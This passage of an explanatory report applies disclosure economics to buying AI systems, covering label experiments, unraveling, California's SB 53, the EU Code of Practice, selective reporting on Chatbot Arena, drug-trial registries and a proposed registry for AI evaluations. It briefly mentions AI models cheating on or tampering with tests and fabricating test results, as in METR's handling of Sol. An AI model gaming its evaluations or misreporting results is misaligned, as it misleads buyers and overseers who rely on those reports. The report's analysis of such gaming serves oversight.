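Here λ is the share of bad systems, γ is the chance that a good system has a high label, and β is the chance that a bad one does. If six of ten systems are bad, and all four good systems and two of the bad ones have high labels, then λ is 0.6, γ is 1 and β is 1/3. The probability that a system with a high label is good is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.2), or two-thirds.

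On average, a decision delegated to a good system earns 27 coins (90% of 30) and one delegated to a bad system earns 4.5. Erlei and colleagues assumed that people working alone would be right 55% of the time and earn 16.5 coins. Someone who picks a system at random therefore expects to gain

0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 − 16.5 = −3 coins

compared with deciding alone. Someone who picks a system with a high label expects to gain

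2/3 × 27 + 1/3 × 4.5 − 16.5 = +3 coins.

In this market, an imperfect label is enough to turn delegation from a mistake into a good idea. The same calculation for the other markets gives these expected gains per decision:

| Bad systems | No disclosure | Partial disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | +3.75 | +7.69 | not tested |
| 6 of 10 | −3 | +3 | not tested |
| 9 of 10 | −9.75 | −6.38 | +10.5 |

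Erlei and colleagues report somewhat different values for the markets with three and nine bad systems, and those values don't follow from their stated parameters. The signs are the same, so their predictions about when people should delegate still hold.

### What participants did

People delegated less when more systems were bad, but they didn't adjust nearly enough. Across the groups with no or partial disclosure, they delegated about 60% of decisions when three systems were bad, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. An average participant should have delegated every decision when three were bad and none when nine were. People overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and 30 rounds of feedback did little to correct their estimates.

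Labels had no significant effect on how often people delegated. They did help people choose better systems:

| Bad systems | Delegations to a bad system, no disclosure | Delegations to a bad system, partial disclosure | Extra coins per ten decisions from partial disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 32.1% | 5.5% | 36.4 |
| 6 of 10 | 56.6% | 34.6% | 23.8 |
| 9 of 10 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 8.0 (not significant) |

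Erlei and colleagues conclude that people became worse at using the labels as bad systems became more common. The labels also became less useful, which seems to account for most of the decline. When six systems were bad, two of the six with high labels were bad, so a participant who always chose a high label would have picked a bad system 33% of the time. Participants actually did so 34.6% of the time, which is almost as good as the labels allowed. When nine were bad, the same strategy would have led to a bad system 75% of the time, but participants picked one 84.5% of the time.

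Full disclosure raised earnings by 91.4 coins per ten decisions compared with no disclosure in the same market. Participants with full disclosure could identify a system that was right 90% of the time, but they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. This cost them an average of 147 coins over the experiment, nearly a fifth of what they would have earned by always delegating to the good system.

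Erlei and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including overconfidence, a wish to stay in control, lingering distrust of AI and risk aversion. Risk aversion is a poor explanation because every right answer paid the same, and even a cautious person is better off with a 90% chance of 30 coins than a 55% chance. The experiment can't distinguish between the other explanations. For evaluators, the result means that an accurate and complete report may still leave many readers unpersuaded.

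### Simulated systems, fixed prices and honest labels

The simulated systems were unusually bad. A system that answers yes-or-no questions correctly 15% of the time does much worse than a coin toss, and anyone who recognised it could profit by doing the opposite of what it advised. Poor real-world AI products are more likely to be right most of the time and fail in a few situations that matter. Participants who struggled to learn from obvious failures might have learned even less from rare ones. But they were members of the public deciding for small sums, and a company's purchasing team would have more expertise and more reason to take care.

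Prices were fixed and sellers couldn't leave the market, so the experiment tested only the buyers' side of Akerlof's argument. In the experiment, a randomly chosen system is worth 20.25 coins on average when three in ten are bad and 13.5 when six in ten are. If supplying a good system cost 15 coins, its seller would be willing to stay in the first market but would leave the second. The experiment doesn't show whether labels would have kept such sellers in the market, or whether buyers would have overpaid, as they did in the study by Hanaki and colleagues.

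The researchers also attached a label to every system, so no seller could hide a bad result, and participants knew how often a bad system would have a high label. Buyers of real systems have to guess how often this happens, and labs can influence it. When six in ten systems are bad, buyers gain by following the labels only if fewer than about 58% of bad systems have a high label. A lab that trains its model on the test questions, or publishes only the tests on which the model did well, can push the true figure above that level while buyers continue to trust the label.

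## What silence tells a buyer: voluntary and compulsory disclosure

In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, every system carried a label, whether or not the label helped its seller. Real labs can choose to publish nothing, and buyers then have to interpret their silence. *Disclosure* means making private information available to others in a form they can check. According to economic theory, if disclosure is free, buyers should suspect that a silent lab has something to hide, and labs that expect this suspicion should disclose even if no law requires it.

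### Why sellers might reveal everything

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both economics papers published in 1981, make versions of this argument. Suppose the quality of labs' systems is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each lab knows its own quality and can prove it at no cost, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

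If every lab stays silent, buyers pay 50 for any system. A lab whose system has a quality of 90 can charge 90 by proving it, and every other lab above 50 has the same reason to disclose. Once these labs disclose, the silent labs' systems are worth only 25 on average, so buyers pay less for them.

| Price of a silent system | Labs that gain by disclosing at that price | Average quality of those still silent |
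|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 to 100 | 25 |
| 25 | 25 to 50 | 12.5 |
| 12.5 | 12.5 to 25 | 6.25 |
| 6.25 | 6.25 to 12.5 | about 3 |

The process cannot stop at any quality above zero. If all labs below some quality *t* stayed silent, buyers would pay *t*/2 for a silent system, and a lab just below *t* could nearly double its price by disclosing. Economists call this *unraveling*. It resembles the collapse of Akerlof's car market, except that good sellers can prove their quality, so they disclose it instead of leaving, and buyers infer that the silent sellers are bad.

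Labs don't disclose everything, so the argument must fail somewhere. It rests on four premises: disclosure is free, buyers can check the claims, buyers know that the lab holds the evidence, and buyers are sceptical of silence. All four are at least partly false for AI, and their failures have different effects.

### When disclosure is costly or claims can't be checked

Robert Verrecchia added a cost to the argument in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Suppose proving quality costs a lab 20. A lab of quality *t* keeps *t* − 20 if it discloses and gets *t*/2 if it stays silent along with everyone below it. The lab on the borderline does equally well either way:

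t − 20 = t/2, so t = 40

Labs with quality below 40 now stay silent, and their average quality is 20. A buyer who assumed the worst of them would be wrong about nearly all of them. The lab at 39 is worth almost twice the 20 it receives, but it would keep only 19 after paying to prove its quality, so it stays silent. If proof cost 50 or more, no lab would disclose at all.

Disclosure takes an AI lab staff time and computing power, may delay a launch, and could give rivals or attackers useful details. These drawbacks probably vary a good deal by subject. A lab can publish a coding score easily, but a full account of how it guards its models against theft might help a thief. Silence about security is therefore a weaker sign of trouble than silence about coding.

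If buyers can't check claims, the argument fails. Every lab can claim a quality of 100, so buyers ignore the claims and go back to paying 50. A lab with excellent private evidence is then no better off than one with none. Outside evaluation can give buyers a way to check claims, provided the evaluator would have reported a bad result.

### When buyers don't know whether the lab has evidence

Silence may also be innocent. Ronald Dye explored this possibility in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose disclosure is free again, but only half of labs have evidence of their quality and buyers can't tell which half. Of every 100 labs, 50 have nothing to show, and their average quality is 50. The other 50 have evidence, and those below some quality *t* hide it. There are *t*/2 of these, and their average quality is also *t*/2. Buyers pay the average quality of all the silent systems,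 and at the borderline this equals *t*:

(50 × 50 + t/2 × t/2) ÷ (50 + t/2) = t

The solution is about 41. Labs with evidence of a quality below 41 keep it to themselves, and buyers can't punish them without also punishing labs that never had any evidence. The more labs that buyers believe to have evidence, the harder it becomes to hide:

| Labs with evidence | Those with evidence stay silent below | Share of silent labs that are hiding something |
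|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 75% | 33 | 50% |
| 90% | 24 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |

This may be the most useful of the results for buyers, because it means they should interpret the same silence differently on different subjects. Leading labs routinely test new models for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, so a launch document that omitted those tests would be a bad sign. But if the software firm considering Sol finds nothing about how often the model introduces subtle faults into old accounting software, OpenAI may simply never have measured that. The firm can ask whether a test exists before asking for its results. A lab may refuse to answer that question too, but it would be harder for the lab to claim that the answer would help an attacker.

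### When buyers aren't suspicious enough

Even when silence is a bad sign, buyers may not read it as one. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game designed so that the other premises held. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a receiver or stay silent. The sender couldn't lie, and disclosure was free. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones.

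Senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. If unraveling had worked, only senders with a 1 would have been willing to stay silent, and receivers would have guessed 1 whenever they saw nothing. Jin and colleagues also asked both sides what they expected. Senders predicted receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and their predictions were strongly related to how much they withheld, so they seem to have stayed silent because they correctly expected receivers to guess too high. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

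In an extreme case, a receiver treats silence as uninformative and guesses 3, the average of the five numbers. Senders with a 1 or a 2 then gain by staying silent, and the numbers they hide average 1.5, half the receiver's guess.

Feedback helped in the experiment because receivers could learn what the silent senders had been hiding. Buyers of AI systems seldom find out what a lab has withheld, especially when it concerns a rare failure. A regulator or an insurer that deals with many labs over several years has a better chance of learning. The lesson for policymakers, according to a column on the experiment for VoxEU, an economics site, is to help customers "understand the sound of silence".

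Even a small share of trusting buyers can keep some labs silent. On the same scale from 0 to 100, suppose labs below *t* stay silent. Half of buyers trust them and pay 50 for a silent system, while the other half correctly pay *t*/2. A silent lab then receives 25 + *t*/4 on average, which equals *t* when *t* is about 33. The trusting buyers pay 50 for systems worth about 17 on average. If only a tenth of buyers are trusting, labs below about 9 stay silent.

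The examples so far give very different values for the same behaviour:

| What goes wrong | Who stays silent | Average quality of silent systems |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only a lab at 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure costs 20 | Labs below 40 | 20 |
| Half of labs have no evidence | Those labs, and labs with evidence of a quality below 41 | 41 |
| Half of buyers treat silence as no news | Labs below 33 | 17 |
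| Nobody can check claims | It makes no difference who speaks | 50 |

Several of the premises usually fail at once, so none of these figures is a forecast. They suggest that a system whose seller stays silent is typically below average but not the worst on the market.

### How to score a lab that won't say

Organisations that publish ratings of labs must also decide how to interpret silence. When a lab hasn't disclosed something, they can either give it a bad score or score it on their own best guess. Buck Shlegeris describes this as a conflict between incentives and accuracy. If raters use their best guess, a lab that is doing surprisingly badly is better off hiding it. If they give bad scores for silence, outsiders can't take the scores at face value, and labs can discredit the scores by saying that the rater has no idea what is going on.

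Shlegeris thinks the second problem is probably worst with people who have inside information, such as the lab's own employees. His example is AI Lab Watch, a site that scored AI companies on safety. It initially rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little about its security, and some people at Google DeepMind said this made the ratings less credible or usable. Employees are among the most important people for a rating to influence, since they could press for changes from within.

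The conflict is smaller than it looks when the premises of unraveling hold. Suppose one lab deserves a security score of 70 and another deserves 30, and an evaluator gives each a best guess of 50. The better lab discloses. The evaluator should then lower its guess for the silent lab, since a lab with good security would probably have disclosed too. With many labs, an evaluator that kept revising this way would follow the steps of the first table, and its best guess for the labs still silent would end up close to the worst score.

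The two methods give different results when labs have good reasons to be silent. If disclosure costs 20, the accurate guess for a silent lab is 20, and a score of zero is unfair to almost all silent labs. Labs probably have good reasons to be silent about security, which may be why the Google score drew complaints. An evaluator can also unintentionally give labs more reason to stay silent. Shlegeris points out that ratings designed to compare companies are good for putting pressure on them, but can give a company more to lose by sharing private information with the evaluator.

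One solution is to publish two figures, such as "estimated security 40, with 2 of 10 questions answered". Readers can use the estimate to judge risk and the count to reward openness. But a lab whose true score is 10 will still prefer an estimate of 40 to disclosing the truth, so the count helps only if somebody acts on it.

Buyers can assume the worst about silence more easily than evaluators can, because a buyer only has to decide what to purchase, while an evaluator needs people to believe its scores. The software firm could send ten questions to each lab and treat every blank as the worst answer, without having to persuade anyone that the worst answer is true. It would risk losing a good supplier that had a legitimate reason for silence, and a small customer might get no reply from any lab. A government department or a large insurer would have more success. Shlegeris suspects it may be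 hard to persuade people to accept assessments that assume the worst, but thinks it is plausibly worth trying.

### What California requires

Governments can also require disclosure. *California SB 53* (2025), which became law that September, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its fuller duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois as the other states with such laws, and calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

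A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess such risks and the safeguards against them. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved."

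SB 53 doesn't require a company to use an outside evaluator, name any evaluator it does use, or publish the evaluator's reports. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, an earlier version would have required annual third-party audits starting in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Legislators left that requirement out of the final law.

The wording about third-party involvement mainly addresses buyers' uncertainty about whether evidence exists. A lab that used no outside evaluator now has to say so, and buyers no longer have to wonder whether it is hiding a bad review. Even this modest change could matter. In Dye's example, when the share of labs known to have evidence rises from 50% to 90%, the quality below which labs stay silent falls from 41 to 24, even though no lab is required to publish a result. But "extent" is vague, and a company might comply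 by saying only that external experts took part in testing.

SB 53 also makes claims somewhat easier to trust by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban probably wouldn't cover Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2", which was literally true, or an honest mistake such as its eleven-month gap in classifiers. Companies may redact text to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify what they removed as far as those concerns permit, so readers can see that something is missing.

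Critics doubt that SB 53 is enough. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which laid the groundwork for the law, took "trust but verify" as its motto and recommended independent checks on industry claims as well as transparency. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes that report's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient" and argues that, without a strong requirement for third-party verification, officials may enforce SB 53 only in egregious cases. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, but agrees that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

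The law is of limited use to ordinary buyers because it focuses on catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The software firm won't learn from these reports whether Sol fabricates test results. The reports are also due only when a company releases a model. For models it uses internally, such as Anthropic's unreleased Model 2, a large developer sends summaries of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, usually every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

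### What the European Code requires

European rules require more disclosure, but mostly to regulators. The American law firm DWT writes in *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) that California requires disclosure to the public, while the EU's AI Act requires it to regulators. The Act's duties are binding. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to meet them. What follows applies to labs that have signed the Code's safety and security chapter and whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

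Those labs must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate each such model, with two exceptions. The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, judged partly by whether it scores no higher on relevant tests. The reference model can be one that went on sale before the Code came out in July 2025, so it may never have had an outside evaluation. The second exception covers a lab that looked early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, but failed to appoint one. That lab must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

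Before selling the model, the lab writes a report for the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models. The report includes any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and explains why the lab chose those evaluators. A lab that used no outside evaluators must justify this under one of the exceptions. The report must also include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them.

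The public may get much less than the AI Office. Labs publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office may have the full version, so a European buyer who finds no public report can't conclude that the lab is hiding something from everyone.

The two sets of rules repair different premises:

| Premise that fails | SB 53 | EU Code |
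|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is free | Labs must publish despite the cost, but can redact | The full report goes to a regulator, so rivals learn less |
| Buyers can check claims | Bans false and misleading statements | Requires outside evaluation, with exceptions, and samples of test results |
| Buyers know whether evidence exists | Labs must summarise outside evaluators' involvement | Labs must explain to the AI Office why they used no evaluator |
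| Buyers are sceptical of silence | Buyers must still interpret the report | Specialists read the report on the public's behalf |

Under the European approach, buyers depend on the AI Office to notice a problem and act, which it has had the power to do since August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines. The Office sent labs its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

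The Office has modest resources: *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the staff of its evaluation unit at 36. The Office also may not hear about problems before everyone else. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports a complaint by Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament. He said the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. The Code asks labs to report serious cybersecurity breaches to the Office within five days of learning that their model was involved.

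A buyer can treat the regulator's inaction as evidence in a system's favour. Suppose the buyer is 50% confident that a system is good, and the AI Office never acts against good systems. If there is a 60% chance that it would have acted against a bad one by now, its inaction raises the buyer's confidence to 71%. If the chance is only 10%, confidence rises to 53%. Four months after the powers took effect, 10% seems closer to the truth than 60%.

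### Could compulsion stop labs from looking?

A duty to publish bad results gives labs a reason not to test. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite analysed this problem in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), and Dye's example shows why it arises. A lab that doesn't know its own quality and has no evidence receives 41. If it runs a test and disclosure is voluntary, it can publish any result above 41 and hide the rest, which earns it about 59 on average and makes the test worth 17 points to the lab.

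Now suppose the law requires labs to publish every result they have. Buyers no longer suspect a lab with no results, because they know it hasn't tested, and they pay it the average of 50. If it tests, it will receive more than 50 for good results and less for bad ones, but still 50 on average. Compulsory disclosure therefore removes the lab's financial reason to test, and if the test costs anything, the lab won't run it.

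The obvious fix is to make testing compulsory as well. The EU Code does this, and it needs to, because requiring all relevant results would otherwise give labs a strong reason to avoid testing. SB 53 relies on labs' own promises. A large developer must follow its published framework, so it can't skip a test it has committed to, but it writes the framework and could commit to very little. Under either set of rules, a lab might still choose an easy test or stop investigating once it has met the minimum. To prevent this, the Code requires rigorous evaluations and states that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most of them.

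Another reply is that labs have their own reasons to find faults. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of revealing a flaw, and fixing the flaw early saves the lab $8 million. The expected saving is $1.6 million, more than the test costs, so the lab runs it. If publishing the flaw were compulsory and lost the lab $5 million in sales, the expected benefit would fall to 20% of $3 million, or $600,000, and the lab would not run the test. If the lab only had to tell a regulator, at a cost of $1 million, the expected benefit would be $1.4 million and the test would be worth running.

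This is the best argument for the confidential channels in both sets of rules, and for the Code's statement that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Confidentiality keeps labs looking for problems, but it also means buyers learn less about what the labs find.

The objection also assumes that a lab without test results knows no more than its buyers, but developers usually have at least a rough idea of how good a model is from working with it. A lab that expects a good result has a reason to test and publish, so buyers should become suspicious of one that doesn't. Unraveling can then start again, with labs under pressure to test rather than to disclose results they already have. This works only if buyers can see which labs have been tested and by whom, which is a reason to make SB 53's vague phrase about the "extent" of outside involvement more precise.

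Finally, outsiders can look for problems that a lab would rather not find. Bommasani and colleagues recommend *safe harbours*, which legally protect third-party evaluators who test systems responsibly without the company's invitation. These evaluators don't lose sales by finding a flaw and can publish it whether or not the lab wanted to know, but they can test only what the lab has released.

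## Selective reporting and registries of evaluations

A lab can mislead buyers while publishing only true results if it tests its system many times and chooses which results to publish. *Selective reporting* means publishing some results and omitting others depending on what they showed. A buyer who sees one favourable result therefore also needs to know how many results the lab had to choose from.

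### One pass out of how many?

Suppose a bad system has a 5% chance of passing a strict test by luck. A lab that can run the test *n* times gets at least one pass with probability

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

where *a* is the chance of a false pass on each try. One try gives 5%, but 20 tries give 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Suppose also that a good system passes 95% of the time and that the buyer starts 50% confident that the system is good. If the lab ran the test once, a pass raises the buyer's confidence to 95%. If the lab would run it up to 20 times and publish the first pass, nearly all good systems and 64% of bad ones would get a pass, so the buyer's confidence should rise only to 61%. A favourable report from the lenient evaluator who passed 60% of bad systems raised it to the same level. If the buyer could see that the system had passed once and failed 19 times, the buyer would be almost certain that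 it was bad.

Labs can select scores as well as passes. If a lab tests *n* equally good variants whose scores differ only by chance, the best score will overstate their true quality by an amount that grows with *n*:

| Number of tries or variants | Chance of at least one false pass (5% each) | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.2 |
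| 10 | 40% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.9 |
| 27 | 75% | 2.0 |
| 50 | 92% | 2.2 |

Both columns assume independent tries. A model that answers the same fixed questions again will give much the same answers, so 20 repeats may amount to only a few independent tries. But a lab can also vary the prompt, the tools, the time limit or the scoring rule. METR got three very different estimates for Sol from one test by changing only the scoring rule, so a lab that was free to publish only the estimate it liked best could have picked one without running a second test.

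### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of AI models. Users ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operator turns the votes into scores. Labs can also enter unreleased variants under anonymous labels.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted the unreleased variants that appeared in a sample of these contests between January and March 2025. Meta had 27 on the main ranking shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the image-task ranking. Google had 10, the small company Reka had one, and academic labs had none. The operator published scores only for models that labs later released, so a lab could try many variants, release the one that scored best and keep the other scores to itself.

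To find out how much luck alone could affect a score, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operator. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The researchers also simulated the gain from choosing among variants, but they give conflicting figures of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. Several of them work at Cohere, a lab that competes in the ranking, as they acknowledge in the paper.

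Arena, as the operator now calls itself, disputed much of the paper. It said the simulated gain depends on the spread of scores, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. Arena also said that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, and that any lab could test as many variants as capacity allowed. By its count, Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as labs like OpenAI or xAI.

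Arena's estimate of the gain is plausible. After 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, chance alone gives a score a standard deviation of roughly 6 points, so the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high. Arena is also right about the margins of error, but this doesn't answer the complaint, because a lab that picks its best score benefits from differences too small to be meaningful. The two identical copies had margins of about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11, so the best of 27 such copies would score about 22 points too high.

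Real variants usually differ in quality too, so choosing the best one is partly legitimate. If real differences and chance each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 variants will score about 28 points above the average, and about half of that lead will be real. The other half is due to chance and gradually disappears as new votes come in. Most evaluation reports describe a test run only once, before launch, so the published score still includes the part due to chance.

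Arena has since tightened its rules. It first promised to call a score "provisional" if a lab had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Its policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, makes the score of any model that a lab tested anonymously before release "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun. But labs may still test several unreleased variants, see the results privately and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of variants tested at once, for example at three. Scores in the ranking now depend less on luck, but readers still can't see how many variants the lab rejected.

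### What happened to unfavourable drug trials

Medicine has better evidence on selective reporting, because a regulator sometimes holds the results that journals lack. *In the Literature* (2009) recounts a worst case that the psychologist Robert Rosenthal imagined in 1979, in which journals print the 5% of studies that find an effect by luck, while the other 95% sit in researchers' file drawers. At the time, it was hard to find out what was in the drawers.

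American drug companies must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the trials they intend to use for approval, and give it the results. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and looked for each trial in the medical journals.

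| FDA's view of the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |
| All trials | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have seen 48 positive trials of 51, or 94%, while the FDA considered 38 of 74 positive, or 51%. The published trials made the drugs look 32% more effective overall than the full set did, and between 11% and 69% more effective for individual drugs. Turner, Matthews and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the unfavourable trials or journals had rejected them.

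Eleven of the trials were published but conveyed the wrong result, so searching for missing papers would not have exposed them. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, which covers these trials and 31 newer ones, explains that negative trials became positive in print because the published versions omitted unfavourable outcomes or replaced the trial's main outcome with a secondary one.

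Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in an update of *Selective publication of antidepressant trials*, describe a subtler case. Two failed trials of the drug desvenlafaxine were published only in a joint paper, which pooled their results and used a method other than the main one to account for patients who dropped out. The abstract gave the positive pooled result, while the paper reported the two failures on the fifth page of the results.

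The researchers could recognise these switches because the FDA had received the plans before the trials began. *Preregistration* means recording what a study will test, and how, before anyone knows the results. Researchers can still change the plan, but readers can see the change.

### Positive results before and after registration

If researchers produce false successes by choosing outcomes after seeing the results, requiring them to declare an outcome beforehand should reduce the number of successes. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by one American institute. Kaplan and Irvin chose large trials because researchers publish nearly all of them, so few results would be missing from the sample.

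Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all 25 later trials, but none of the earlier ones, on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American public registry, before publication.

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on another heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after the trial, they could have reported success in 12 to 14 of the 25 (48% to 56%), close to the rate before 2000.

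Registration may well explain much of the fall, but this was not a controlled comparison. The registered trials all came later, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have contributed. Ordinary heart care was improving, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute was taking a larger part in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin considered several explanations and found registration the most strongly associated with the change, but said that their design couldn't establish a cause.

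ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but 18 of the 25 registered trials on their list were first funded before then. So for most of these trials, the registry can't show that researchers had fixed the main outcome before they saw any data. A registry meant to prevent selective reporting has to record when each test started as well as when its entry appeared.

Turner and colleagues found a similar improvement in their update, which covers 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Researchers had faithfully published 47% of the unfavourable trials, up from 11% for the older drugs (counted slightly differently than in 2008), and the overstatement of the drugs' effect had halved. This too is a before-and-after comparison, and Turner and colleagues note that lawsuits and publicity about antidepressants might have caused much of the improvement without any new rules.

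Registering a trial also does not guarantee that its results will be reported. The FDA (2026) found no results on ClinicalTrials.gov for 29.6% of the trials that the reporting law very probably covers, and on March 30, 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. The FDA can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day, but its public tracker showed no such fines in the previous five years (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*). The agency could at least count the missing results, though, because the trials were registered.

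### Designing a registry for AI evaluations

A *registry* is a lasting public list of evaluations or systems, entered under set rules. A registry of AI evaluations can't hold every test, because labs test models continually during training, and having to publish every result would give them a reason to test less. A workable rule might cover every test by an outside evaluator and every test that a lab intends to cite to outsiders. Labs could still publish other results but would have to mark them "unregistered", and buyers could then treat each one as the best of an unknown number of results.

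Whoever runs a test registers it before the first scored run. Outsiders who test a released model without the lab's permission can register tests too, since otherwise labs would control the record. The registry's staff confirm who is registering the test but don't approve the plan, because approval would cause delay and let them veto awkward research.

The entry states the claim under test, the set of tasks, the number of variants and runs, the tools and time the model will have, the main measure and the passing score. It also covers foreseeable complications, such as cheating. METR's standard method already counted cheating as failure before the trouble with Sol, so readers could tell which of METR's three figures followed the usual rule.

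The entry also has to specify which version of the model was evaluated. In April 2025 Arena found that the Llama 4 model on its ranking was not the one Meta had released to the public. Arena described the ranked version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It now requires labs that submit a model before release to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release. A registry could also ask for a digital fingerprint of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. For safety claims, the entry would also need to identify the filters, instructions and tools around the model, because a model that is safe with its filters can be dangerous without them.

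Results are due 30 days after the last run or on launch day, whichever comes first. American drug researchers generally get a year to report theirs, but by then many AI buyers would have moved to another model. If no results arrive by the deadline, the entry automatically changes to "overdue".

Nobody can delete a registry entry. If a test stops early, the entry shows who stopped it, when, and what the completed runs found. Without this rule, a lab allowed to withdraw silently from assessments could withdraw from the ones that were going badly. Evaluators may amend their plans, since they sometimes discover broken tasks halfway through, but the registry keeps the old plan beside the new one. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* is a small example of recording changes. In October 2026, Arena recorded that it had changed how it detects failed commands by AI agents, because its previous rules had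 sometimes flagged correct tests as failures.

Some information has to stay confidential. Labs could train on published test questions, and attackers could use details of dangerous capabilities. Even a list of variants can reveal business plans. Meta's rivals, for example, would have learned from 27 new entries that a launch was near. The registry could therefore hide the lab's name and the details until launch or for six months, whichever is shorter, and show only that the evaluator has opened an entry. Without the six-month limit, a lab could hide a bad result by never launching the model.

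A registry also needs someone to check compliance. A public body such as AISI could fairly easily compare a finished report with its registered plan, but finding unregistered tests is much harder. A lab could run tests privately first and register only the ones it expects to pass. An outside evaluator can make this difficult by keeping its questions secret. For a lab's own tests, an inspector would need to sample the lab's computing logs, which few outsiders can access. Buyers should therefore trust a registered outside test more than a registered test by the lab.

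Labs would also need a reason to register their evaluations. Medical journals gave researchers a reason to register trials in 2004, when a committee of leading editors announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance. Turner and colleagues report that registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005, though many journals later failed to apply the rule strictly. Large buyers, insurers and the operators of rankings could encourage AI labs to register by giving no credit to unregistered results.

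### An invented entry

Suppose a lab wants to advertise that its new coding model rarely writes insecure code, and hires an evaluator to test three candidate versions.

| Item | Entered on March 2 | Added by April 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model leaves a serious security flaw in at most 2% of tasks | No change |
| Versions | A, B and C, each with a fingerprint | The lab launches B |
| Runs | 500 secret tasks per version, one attempt each | The lab withdraws C after 200 tasks |
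| Main measure | Tasks with a serious flaw (tampering with the test counts as a flaw) | A: 14 of 500 (2.8%); B: 9 of 500 (1.8%); C: 7 of 200 (3.5%) |
| Pass mark | No more than 10 flaws in 500 tasks | A fails, B passes, C incomplete |
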